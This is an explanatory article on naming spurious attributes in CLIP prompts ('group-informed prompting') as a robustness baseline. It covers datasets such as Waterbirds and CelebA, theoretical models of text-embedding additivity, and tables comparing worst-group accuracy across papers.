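# Naming known spurious attributes in the prompt as a robustness baseline

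## Spurious attributes, groups and classification by prompt

Group-informed prompting is a way of classifying images with a pretrained model. The user writes a set of text descriptions, each naming a class and a feature that might mislead the model. A bird classifier would ordinarily choose between "a waterbird" and "a landbird". With group-informed prompting, it chooses among four descriptions, which pair each kind of bird with a land background and with a water background. The technique needs no training, but someone must know beforehand that backgrounds are a problem. Papers on robustness (roughly, keeping a classifier accurate for unusual examples as well as typical ones) mostly use it as a baseline, a simple method to compare with a more elaborate one.

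### Classifying an image with sentences

The practice is used with contrastive vision-language models, of which CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the best known. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of N pairs and adjusted both encoders to make the embeddings of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairings less similar. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false pairings.

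Nothing in this training mentions a classification task. To get a classifier out of it, the user writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and embeds them all. The class whose text lies closest to the image wins. If u is the embedding of the image and v_k the embedding of the text for class k, both scaled to length one, then

predicted class = the k for which the inner product ⟨u, v_k⟩ is largest.

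For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP also divides the scores by a temperature and converts them into probabilities, which does not change which class scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies descriptions of the classes but no labelled examples. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark for recognizing objects, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images.

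Radford and colleagues note that the procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Changing a sentence therefore changes the classifier, and this takes little extra compute because the user embeds each text once and reuses the embedding for every image. However, everything in the two embeddings counts towards the score, so the classifier cannot separate the bird from the lake behind it.

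### Waterbirds and CelebA

A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the class in some data but does not determine it. The standard example is the background in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

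Each combination of a class and an attribute value forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,057 show waterbirds on water and only 56 (1.2% of the total) show waterbirds on land. The other 3,682 show landbirds, about 184 of them on water under the 5% rule. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the mixed groups, in which the background is not the bird's usual one. A classifier that relies on the background instead of the bird will make nearly all its errors in these groups.

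*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses a small calculation to show how such an error arises in a model like CLIP. It treats an embedding as a mixture of concepts. "Water" and "land" point in opposite directions along one axis, "waterbird" and "landbird" point in opposite directions along another, and the two axes are perpendicular. A picture of a landbird over water might have the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, since the background takes up much of the picture. The text for the waterbird class might be 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, because so many waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, and the text for the landbird class might be 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird. The picture's inner product with the waterbird text is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10, and with the landbird text it is −0.10. The model therefore misclassifies the picture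 as a waterbird, even though the bird has more weight than the background in both texts.

CelebA, the other dataset that nearly every paper in this area uses, contains over 200,000 real photographs of celebrity faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *SegDebias* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in CLIP. Sagawa and colleagues set the task of classifying hair as blond or not blond (papers often just write "dark"), with gender as the spurious attribute. The training set has 162,770 images. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images, compared with 22,880 for blond women.

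### How an average hides a failing group

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where its accuracy is lowest. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard training, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, a gap of 37.3 points. On CelebA, the accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%, a gap of 53.7 points.

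Adila and colleagues count 180 images in the smallest group of the CelebA test set, which has 19,962 images in total. A classifier that got only those 180 wrong would still score 99.1% overall.

The Waterbirds test set is more balanced than the training set. Each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so even the smallest group has 642 of the 5,794 images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers that weighted average by 1.2 points, but lowers a plain average over the test images by 11.1. Two papers can thus report different averages, and different gaps between average and worst-group accuracy, for identical predictions. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting, so it is safer to compare across papers.

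None of this guarantees that CLIP has the problem at all. Nobody trained it on the 95-to-5 split, so any link between waterbirds and water has to come from its pretraining on internet images and captions. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, made this point and then checked, with 11 pretrained models and nine benchmarks. On seven of the nine they saw a clear gap between average and worst-group accuracy. CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder averaged 92.2% on Waterbirds and managed 36.6% on its worst group. (An appendix table in the same paper has 91.0% and 49.8% for what looks like the same setting. The gap is above 40 points either way.)

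On CelebA the same model did much better, with 81.9% accuracy on average and 74.0% on the worst group. Zhang and Ré then used the CelebA training data to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image embeddings. Average accuracy rose to 94.7%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but worst-group accuracy fell to 11.9%.

### Putting the attribute into the prompt

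Zhang and Ré also named group-informed prompting. Their own method was an adapter, a small network trained on CLIP's embeddings. It required group labels only for the validation data, the held-out images on which they chose their settings. They reasoned that anyone with those labels already knows which groups could plausibly appear in the test data and can write that knowledge into the prompts. They listed this approach as "Group Prompt ZS", where ZS stands for zero-shot, and gave "a waterbird on a land background" as an example.

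Waterbirds has four such texts, one per group. As before, the model scores the image against all of them and picks the one with the highest score. That text names a class and a background, and the user keeps only the class. The answer is "landbird" whether the highest-scoring text is "a landbird on a water background" or "a landbird on a land background", so a mistake about the background alone does not make the answer wrong.

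The toy model from Adila and colleagues, extended to four texts, shows what one might hope for. Here is the same picture of a landbird over water, on the assumption that each group prompt mixes its background and its bird in the same 0.4 to 0.6 proportion:

| Group prompt | Toy embedding | Inner product with the image | Answer if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a landbird on a water background | 0.4 water + 0.6 landbird | 0.46 | landbird |
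| a waterbird on a water background | 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird | 0.10 | waterbird |
| a landbird on a land background | 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird | −0.10 | landbird |
| a waterbird on a land background | 0.4 land + 0.6 waterbird | −0.46 | waterbird |

The two middle rows repeat the class prompts, because in this toy example "a waterbird" already meant "a waterbird on water". The group prompts add the two mixed combinations that the class prompts left out, so the picture now has a text that fits it and the error disappears. A real text encoder may not combine bird and background this neatly, and on the benchmarks group prompts sometimes lower worst-group accuracy.

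To get from group scores back to a class, the classifier gives each class the score of its best-scoring attribute value, then picks the class with the highest score. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of this rule. It first rescales each score according to how typical the image is of the group, and it also considers an average over the attribute values as an alternative to the best one. Adila and colleagues describe an earlier method that applies the same idea to subclasses, replacing "dog" with "labrador" and "golden retriever" and mapping the best-scoring name back to "dog".

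Papers that report the baseline under the same name word their prompts differently. Adila and colleagues use bare phrases such as "waterbird with water background". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) uses full captions such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". Every word affects the embedding, so these are strictly speaking different classifiers.

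The class prompts in the comparison were also chosen with some knowledge of the groups. For their zero-shot evaluation, Zhang and Ré tried several templates per dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Their comparison is therefore between a classifier whose template was chosen using group labels and one whose prompts also name the attribute.

### Other ways to supply the same knowledge

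Someone who knows that the background is misleading can do other things with that fact than write it into the label texts.

One approach is conditioning, which compares the classes while holding the attribute value in the prompt fixed. If the picture shows water, the user compares only "a waterbird on a water background" with "a landbird on a water background". Both texts mention water, so the mention should give neither class much of an advantage. Conditioning requires a value for the attribute, which the model itself can predict. PerceptionCLIP is the best-known method of this kind. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues summarize it as first inferring contextual attributes such as the background and then classifying the object given those attributes. If the prediction is uncertain, one can average over the likely values. Group-informed prompting instead compares texts with different backgrounds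 directly, so "a waterbird on a water background" can score higher than "a landbird on a land background" because of the water.

The other is an ignore instruction, such as "do not use the background". It suits language models trained to follow instructions. CLIP cannot follow one, because its text encoder converts any sentence into a vector for comparison with images, and the word "background" would shift that vector even with "do not use" in front of it.

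These methods all start from the same information but have different requirements. Group prompts need a text encoder that represents combinations well. Conditioning needs a correct attribute value, or at least a decent guess. An ignore instruction needs a model that can follow it. A bad result for one method is therefore weak evidence against the others.

### Why it serves as a baseline

A baseline shows what an easy, obvious approach would have achieved. Class prompts are the baseline for a user who knows nothing about the spurious attribute, and group prompts for one who knows the attribute and uses that knowledge with as little effort as possible.

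Group prompts name the spurious attribute, which makes them a natural comparison for methods that are not given it. RoboShot, proposed by Adila and colleagues, asks a language model for the "biased/spurious differences" between waterbirds and landbirds, turns the answers into vectors and removes those directions from the image embeddings. The user never names the background. Adila and colleagues stress that group prompts contain information RoboShot lacks, and they count this in RoboShot's favour where it does better. This reasoning is fair up to a point, because a method that beats group prompts without being given the attribute cannot owe its lead to having more information.

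But group prompts are only one way to use knowledge of the attribute, and possibly a poor one, so beating them does not show that the knowledge is worthless. A method would have to beat a strong use of the same knowledge to show that. One candidate is group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), a training method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for this method. However, it needs a labelled training set, which a zero-shot user does not have.

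*SAGE* (2025), which presents a way to choose prompts without prior knowledge of the spurious attribute, does not test group prompts. It compares its zero-shot results with those of class prompts, RoboShot and TIE*, a method from Lu and colleagues that infers each image's attribute from prompts describing the possible values. The results therefore do not show whether writing the background into the prompt would have worked as well.

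## What theory predicts when the attribute is named

Group prompts corrected the toy landbird over water because each text contained only its own bird and background. This could fail in a real model if the text encoder combines the two less cleanly, or if the class name adds an associated background even when the text names a different one. Several papers contain mathematical models that bear on these points, though most had other purposes. The models disagree about whether naming the attribute should help at all.

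### Three ways to get a class from group prompts

Let x be the image, y a class and z a value of the spurious attribute. The group prompt that names y and z has score s(y, z), the inner product of the prompt's embedding with the image embedding u of x.

In this notation, the usual baseline is:

best prompt: choose the y with the largest max_z s(y, z).

Conditioning on the true attribute value z* is:

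true value: choose the y with the largest s(y, z*).

For a value that the user does not know, An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, weight the possibilities by the model's own estimate:

weighted sum: choose the y with the largest Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x).

Both probabilities come from the same scores:

p(y | x, z) = exp s(y, z) / Σ_y′ exp s(y′, z)

p(z | x) = Σ_y exp(s(y, z)/τ) / Σ_z′ Σ_y exp(s(y, z′)/τ)

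The first compares the classes within one background. The second estimates the background, with a temperature τ that the user sets. Users who don't trust the estimate much can flatten it by setting τ above 1. An and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the background from texts without a class, such as "a photo of an object, on water".

The best-prompt rule is a limiting case of the weighted sum. As τ approaches zero, p(z | x) puts all its weight on the background in the top-scoring prompt, and the highest-scoring class for that background is the class in that prompt. An and colleagues point out that at τ = 1 the denominators cancel, so each class's score is Σ_z exp s(y, z). For very large τ, every background gets equal weight.

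At τ = 1, the total's behavior depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a class scores 0.30 with one background and 0.28 with the other. The exponentials are 1.35 and 1.32, so both backgrounds contribute about equally to the total. But CLIP's training multiplies the scores by a learned factor, which Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) put at almost 100 in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*. With a factor of 100, the first exponential is 7.4 times the second, so the total behaves much like a maximum over the backgrounds. Two implementations of the same weighted sum can therefore behave quite differently if only one applies the factor.

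### When all three rules choose the same class

There is a simple condition under which none of this matters. The derivation that follows does not come from any of the papers cited here, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose the embedding of every group prompt is a class part plus an attribute part:

v(y, z) = c_y + b_z.

The score then splits in the same way, s(y, z) = ⟨u, c_y⟩ + ⟨u, b_z⟩.

All three rules choose the class with the largest ⟨u, c_y⟩. The best-prompt rule gives each class the score ⟨u, c_y⟩ + max_z ⟨u, b_z⟩, and the true-value rule gives it ⟨u, c_y⟩ + ⟨u, b_z*⟩. In both scores, the second term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the ranking. In the weighted sum, the factor exp⟨u, b_z⟩ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(y | x, z) and cancels, leaving exp⟨u, c_y⟩ / Σ_y′ exp⟨u, c_y′⟩. This quantity does not depend on z, and the weights p(z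 | x) add up to one, so the sum equals it whatever the weights are.

If additivity held exactly, conditioning on the wrong background would give the same answer as conditioning on the right one, so a poor estimate of the background would do no harm. It also wouldn't matter if "a waterbird on a water background" beat "a landbird on a land background" because of the water, since the landbird has a prompt with water in it too.

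Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) interpret additivity in terms of probabilities in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*. They treat a model's scores as log probabilities of text-image pairs and show that the embeddings decompose into a sum exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image. For birds, this means that, given the image, the background named in the caption provides no further information about which bird the caption names.

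They also discuss a weaker condition that is easier to believe, which is that the ranking of the classes does not depend on the context in the prompt. If "waterbird" scores higher than "landbird" when both prompts mention water, it must also score higher when both mention land. This is enough for the three rules to agree. A class that scores higher within every background also has the higher weighted sum over backgrounds. It also has the higher best prompt, because its prompt with the same background as the other class's best prompt already scores higher. So if two of the rules disagree about an image, the ranking of the classes must change with the named background, and the additive model is wrong for that image. Checking whether the best-prompt rule and the weighted sum disagree needs no labels.

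Additivity can be tested with even less computation, using four text embeddings and no images. It requires the difference between the embeddings of "a waterbird on a water background" and "a landbird on a water background" to be the same vector as the difference between the embeddings of the two texts with a land background.

CLIP's embeddings are almost certainly not exactly additive, if only because CLIP scales each to length one. If "waterbird" and "water" point in similar directions, their sum is long, and dividing by its length shrinks the embeddings of matched prompts more than those of mixed ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested how close real embeddings are to additive. It embedded 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", separately and together, and computed the cosine between the joint embedding and the sum of the separate ones. CLIP's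 text encoders averaged 0.87 to 0.91. Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.99, and BERT, a language model that adjusts each word to its context, scored 0.79. In a similar test on 300,000 images with objects pasted onto backgrounds, CLIP's image encoders scored about 0.8 and those of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, scored about 0.9.

These figures support only rough additivity. A cosine of 0.90 leaves a component of length 0.44 at right angles to the sum, which could easily change which of two similar prompts scores higher. In CLIP, the texts for the separate words also had cosines of 0.61 to 0.70 with each other, so part of the agreement reflects what all these texts have in common. The joint texts simply listed the words, as in "a photo of a bird, swamp", which is easier to represent as a sum than "a bird on a swamp background".

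Trager and colleagues tested additivity more directly, on classification. They took the prompts for all combinations of an object and an attribute, replaced each embedding with its best additive approximation, and classified again. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in various states, object accuracy rose from 47.8% with the original combined prompts to 50.8% with the additive version. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, it fell from 55.7% to 55.3%. Removing the non-additive part of the text embeddings therefore lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so that part was not helping CLIP recognize objects.

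*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives a possible reason. It reports that CLIP's text and image embeddings each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the two are misaligned, so image-text similarity barely reflects this information. For most group prompts this need not matter, since a list containing "blond" and "man" already identifies the group. Waterbirds is an exception because "a waterbird on a land background" and "a landbird on a water background" are built from the same parts (water, land and bird). An encoder that treated "waterbird" as "water" plus "bird" and ignored word order would give both texts the same embedding.

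### The background that a class name implies

If the rules agree, then the class parts c_y decide everything, and naming the attribute can change an answer only if these differ from the embeddings of the class prompts. Suppose the class prompt for y contains the same class part plus a mixture of backgrounds, where π(z | y) is the share of background z that the bare name implies:

w_y = c_y + Σ_z π(z | y) b_z.

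With two classes and two backgrounds, the class prompts differ by

w_waterbird − w_landbird = (c_waterbird − c_landbird) + [π(water | waterbird) − π(water | landbird)] (b_water − b_land).

The last term makes the classifier respond to the background. This term is absent when two group prompts name the same background, provided that the named background replaces the one implied by the bird's name. If "a waterbird on a land background" still implies water, as "waterbird" alone does, the term remains and naming the background does not help.

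The toy example from Adila and colleagues shows how much displacement is enough to misclassify an image. The image was 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, and the group prompts classified it correctly, by 0.46 to 0.10. If each class name keeps a residual weight r on its usual background, the landbird text becomes (0.4 − r) water + 0.6 landbird and scores 0.46 − 0.7r. The waterbird text becomes (0.4 + r) water + 0.6 waterbird and scores 0.10 + 0.7r, which is the higher score once r exceeds about 0.26.

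| Residual weight r | "a landbird on a water background" | "a waterbird on a water background" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.10 | landbird (right) |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | landbird (right) |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | waterbird (wrong) |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.38 | waterbird (wrong) |

The scores cross at r = 0.36/1.4, or about 0.26. The class prompts had a background weight of 0.4, so naming has to displace a little over a third of it. At r = 0.4 it displaces none, and the waterbird text leads by 0.20, as with the class prompts. (These figures ignore normalization. Scaling the texts to length one moves the crossing to about 0.35, because the matched text is longer and loses more.) The crossing point also depends on the image. If the background makes up 0.9 of the image embedding instead of 0.7, the error returns at r = 0.07.

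Anyone with the text encoder can check for displacement by measuring how far the difference between the two class prompts' embeddings points from land towards water, then measuring the same for two group prompts that share a background. If the second measurement is no smaller than the first, naming the background has caused no displacement.

*SAGE* uses an integral to explain why a bare class name implies a background. The probability of an image given "a photo of a landbird" is an average over whatever the caption doesn't mention, such as the background, weighted by how strongly the caption implies it. When nearly all landbird pictures show land, the caption implies land with a probability close to one, and the model aligns the text with land as well as with the bird. *SAGE* turns this into a theorem, which holds that such a model favours the wrong class for a bird on the other class's background.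 The integral is more useful than the theorem, because the proof takes the probability of the right class to be close to zero and so assumes most of its conclusion.

Uchiyama and colleagues give a sharper version of the same idea. They explain that a contrastive model at its optimum satisfies

exp(a⟨u, v_t⟩) / Z(x) = p(t | x) / p(t),

where t is a text, a is the learned factor from above, and Z(x) depends only on the image. By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side also equals p(x | t) / p(x). For a given image, then, the text with the highest score is the one that makes the image most probable. They use this to weight training data and measure how informative an image is, but it also has a consequence for group prompts. The score of a class prompt follows

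p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | y, z) p(z | y),

which contains p(z | y), the frequency of each background for that class in the pretraining data. The score of a group prompt follows p(x | y, z) alone. Naming the background removes the frequency.

Suppose 5% of waterbird pictures and 95% of landbird pictures show land. With class prompts, an ideal model correctly classifies a waterbird standing unmistakably on land only if the picture is more than 19 times as probable for a waterbird on land as for a landbird on land, because this ratio has to overcome the ratio of 95 to 5. With group prompts, the ratio only has to exceed 1. On this account, naming the attribute helps a great deal, especially for the mixed groups.

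The account assumes that CLIP has learned the ratio exactly, even for captions that are rare in its training data, such as "a waterbird on a land background". An and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the true combination of class and attribute scores at least as high as every other combination. If that held for every image, the best-prompt rule would never make a mistake, so the assumption can only hold as a tendency. They supported it by comparing matching and mismatching attribute descriptions on altered ImageNet pictures.

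Lu and colleagues offer a data model in which one can work out what happens to each group. The image embedding has one coordinate for the background, normally distributed around +1 or −1, and another for the bird, also distributed around +1 or −1. The prompts act as a linear classifier. Their formula gives the accuracy in each group, and they use it to find the best way of shifting the image embeddings. It can equally describe a change of prompts. Let the classifier put weight 1 on the bird and r on the background, and set both variances to one. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

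accuracy in mixed groups = Φ((1 − r) / √(1 + r²))

accuracy in matched groups = Φ((1 + r) / √(1 + r²))

At r = 0.5, the classifier gets 67% of the mixed groups and 91% of the matched groups right. If naming the background brings r down to zero, both become 84%, a gain of 17 points for the worst group and a loss of 7 for the matched groups. The effect on average accuracy depends on the weighting: it falls from 90% to 84% with 95% matched images, but rises from 79% to 84% with equal groups. Accuracy in the matched groups is therefore the clearest test. A shift of weight away from the background could not explain a drop in both kinds of group. In this model, displacement alone also cannot lower worst-group accuracy, yet some benchmark results show a drop.

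The best evidence that class names imply a background comes from Trager and colleagues, who averaged the group prompts of each class over the attribute values. If the embeddings are additive, this leaves the class part plus a background part common to all classes, so the average makes the same choices as the three rules. With the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% with class prompts to 64.6% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to 83.9% on CelebA. The attribute no longer distinguished the classes in the averaged prompts, so the class prompts must have contained something that the averaged prompts did not. The result does not show that the best-prompt rule would have done equally well, since the real embeddings are only roughly additive.

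### A model of pretraining in which naming cannot help

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*. They study what contrastive pretraining learns when the pretraining data contains the same spurious correlation as the task.

In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attribute z equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each image has three parts:

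x_r, normally distributed around y with variance σ_r² (the robust feature, such as the shape of the bird)

x_z = z (the spurious feature, such as the background)

x_n, random noise unrelated to either.

The background is exact while the bird is noisy, and this asymmetry is important. There are four equally common captions, which amount to "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". The images for "waterbird" are random images with y = +1, those for "water" are random images with z = +1, and so on. No caption names both a bird and a background.

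An image encoder φ and a text encoder ω then minimize

−2 E[φ(x)·ω(t)] + E[(φ(x)·ω(t))²],

where the first average runs over true pairs and the second over images and texts chosen independently. This is the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of CLIP's loss that one can solve exactly. The encoders are linear and produce two features each.

In the solution given by Theorem 4.2, "y = a" and "z = a" both become [1, a], so the text features for the label and the attribute are identical. "Waterbird" and "water" share the features [1, 1], and "landbird" and "land" share [1, −1].

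The reason is the overlap between the captions' images. When p = 0.95, 95% of the images that fit "waterbird" also fit "water". In Setlur and colleagues' overlap matrix, the strongest pattern is a constant that all four texts share, with strength 2. The second strongest is the contrast between waterbird and water on one side and landbird and land on the other, with strength 2p = 1.9. The pattern that would separate the bird words from the background words has strength 2 − 2p = 0.1. An encoder with room for only two features keeps the first two patterns and drops this one.

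Theorem 4.1 follows from there. To classify the bird, the model compares [1, 1] with [1, −1], so only the second image feature counts. That feature is

sin θ · x_r / √(σ_r² + 1) + cos θ · x_z,

and θ shrinks as the bird becomes noisier, which leaves mostly the background. To classify the background, the model makes the very same comparison. There is one classifier with two names, and it responds to the background. In the mixed groups, where bird and background disagree, every correct answer about the background is a wrong answer about the bird. With k₁ and k₂ as positive constants and σ_r not too small, the worst-group errors are

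label: ½ erfc(−k₁ p σ_r)

attribute: ½ erfc(k₂ p σ_r).

The function erfc equals 1 at zero and rises towards 2 for negative arguments, so the label error exceeds 50%. The attribute error is small. The theorem assumes unlimited pretraining data, so more data of the same kind would not fix the model.

Setlur and colleagues do not extend the theory to group prompts. The obvious extension is to add the features of the two words. Then:

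a waterbird on water: [1, 1] + [1, 1] = [2, 2]

a waterbird on land: [1, 1] + [1, −1] = [2, 0]

a landbird on water: [1, −1] + [1, 1] = [2, 0]

a landbird on land: [1, −1] + [1, −1] = [2, −2]

The prompts for the two mixed groups are identical, so every image gets the same score on both. One of the matched prompts always scores higher than these two unless the second image feature is exactly zero. The best-prompt rule therefore gives the same answers as the class prompts, and so do the other two rules.

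The identical features depend on having only two features, one of which is a constant, but naming the background still doesn't help without that restriction. Suppose each caption instead gets the linear score that minimizes its own loss. By my calculation, which is not in the paper, the attribute captions then put zero weight on x_r, so their scores depend only on the background. With q = 2p − 1, the label captions weight x_r and x_z in the ratio 1 − q² to σ_r² q. "Waterbird" and "water" now have different features, but label accuracy in the mixed groups still falls below 50% once σ_r² exceeds (1 − q²)/q, which is only 0.21 when p = 0.95. Adding the background's features doesn't change the predictions, because it adds the same amount to both classes' scores. Naming fails here because addition keeps the full class-prompt features, including the implied background, just as r = 0.4 did in the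 bird example.

CLIP clearly violates the strict form of the theory's prediction. If one classifier identified both bird and background, its accuracies for the two in a mixed group would add up to 100%. Setlur and colleagues measured at least 90.6% accuracy for the background in every Waterbirds group, which would leave at most 9.4% for the bird in the mixed groups. CLIP's worst-group accuracy for the bird was 59.4%. As the theory predicts, CLIP identifies the background much more easily than the bird, but its features for the two have not collapsed into one.

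The captions are the other weak point. An and colleagues note that real captions often mention the object and its surroundings together. A model trained on many captions like "a duck on the grass" may therefore have learned something that adding "duck" and "grass" would not give it. Setlur and colleagues' four captions exclude this by construction. If group prompts reliably distinguish waterbirds on land from landbirds on water, the text encoder has learned more than their model allows.

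## Benchmark comparisons of class prompts and group prompts

The theoretical accounts are consistent with either a large gain or no gain from naming the attribute. Several robustness papers test this by replacing class prompts with group prompts, keeping the model and images fixed, and comparing the errors. Group prompts help in some of these comparisons but not in others, and the results sometimes conflict even for the same model and dataset.

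### The original comparison

Zhang and Ré ran the experiment on two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-L/14, a larger network that splits an image into a grid of patches 14 pixels wide. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two datasets from BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet in which each class is a broad category with several subclasses. Each cell gives accuracy with class prompts, then with group prompts.

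| Model | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 36.6 → 55.9 | 92.2 → 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 74.0 → 70.8 | 81.9 → 82.6 |
| ResNet-50 | BREEDS Living-17 | 6.0 → 30.0 | 86.7 → 90.6 |
| ResNet-50 | BREEDS Nonliving-26 | 6.0 → 56.0 | 72.3 → 87.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 25.7 → 27.4 | 87.3 → 85.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 62.1 → 72.4 | 71.9 → 81.8 |
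| ViT-L/14 | BREEDS Living-17 | 4.0 → 48.0 | 86.6 → 96.6 |

With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, naming the background in the prompt seems to displace the one the class prompt implies. The worst group gains 19.3 points and the average loses 4.4, as we would expect if the usual backgrounds helped the classifier less. The appendix gives a different worst-group score for the class prompts, 49.8%, which would cut the gain to 6.1 points. It is probably a real zero-shot score, because Zhang and Ré report the same 49.8% and 91.0% for WiSE-FT, which mixes the zero-shot classifier with a trained one. The scores would match if the best mixture on the validation data was all zero-shot.

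With ViT-L/14, the gain on Waterbirds is 1.7 points. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 test images each, this amounts to about 11 images.

The largest gains are on BREEDS, but they provide little evidence about spurious attributes because the dataset's groups are subclasses. The "ape" class, for example, contains gibbons and gorillas, so a group prompt gives the model information about the class itself by including gorillas as apes. BREEDS also has no mixed groups, since no other class contains gorillas. Waterbirds and CelebA are the only datasets in the table where the added words name a spurious attribute, and performance on the worst group improved in three of four comparisons on these datasets.

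Even the gains on BREEDS depend on the baseline accuracy with class prompts. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training robust classifiers on top of CLIP, reports worst-group accuracies on Living-17 of 38.0% for ResNet-50 and 48.0% for ViT-L/14 with class prompts alone. Zhang and Ré reached the same 48.0% by naming the subclasses. Zhu and colleagues wrote "a photo of a" before the class name, while Zhang and Ré wrote "This is a picture of a". Their test images may also differ, since each team assembled its own version of the dataset.

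### Twelve comparisons on four models

Adila and colleagues repeated the comparison with two sizes of CLIP and two related models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. ALIGN was trained on noisier captions, and AltCLIP swaps in a multilingual text encoder. Their third dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, so the attribute is the picture's style. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, again with class prompts first.

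| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 43.5 | 72.7 → 74.9 | 82.1 → 82.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 10.4 | 74.3 → 68.9 | 79.8 → 86.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 → 5.8 | 77.2 → 67.4 | 77.1 → 65.0 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 → 29.4 | 79.7 → 79.0 | 82.6 → 85.4 |

Compared with class prompts, group prompts raise worst-group accuracy in five of the twelve comparisons and lower it in seven, with a mean change of −5.7 points. The model seems to matter more than the dataset, since group prompts help ViT-B/32 on all three datasets and hurt ALIGN on all three.

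ALIGN's result on Waterbirds is the most extreme. With group prompts, its average accuracy barely changes, from 72.0% to 72.5%, but its worst-group accuracy drops by 44.5 points. A classifier that answered "landbird" to every picture would average 77% and get 0% on its worst group. ALIGN with group prompts scores below that on average and only a little above it on the worst group. It may be answering "landbird" far too often, but this is a guess because the paper does not give accuracies for the other groups.

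### Results from 2025 and 2026

Both of these papers are old by the field's standards, but newer ones still include the baseline. Zhu and colleagues used fairly similar wording for their class and group prompts. For Waterbirds, they changed the class prompt "a type of bird, a photo of a waterbird" to the group prompt "a type of bird, a photo of a waterbird on land". For CelebA, "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" became "a photo of a celebrity, a man with blond hair". They added MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and used prompts such as "a photo of an indoor cat".

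Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the baseline for three versions of CLIP in their 2026 paper on density-aware translation. The next table gives worst-group accuracy from both papers.

| Paper and model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 54.2 → 46.4 | 55.0 → 53.4 | 86.2 → 84.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 26.5 → 25.4 | 27.0 → 66.9 | 93.2 → 93.9 |
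| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 35.4 → 49.8 | 69.7 → 70.6 | – |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 → 43.5 | 78.9 → 74.9 | – |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 → 10.4 | 73.4 → 68.9 | – |

Naming the background in the prompt raises ResNet-50's score on Waterbirds by 19.3 points (or 6.1) in one paper and 14.5 in another, but lowers it by 7.8 in the third. The changes on MetaShift are too small to interpret. Its test set has 65 outdoor cats, and the ResNet-50 scores correspond to a drop from 56 to 55 classified correctly.

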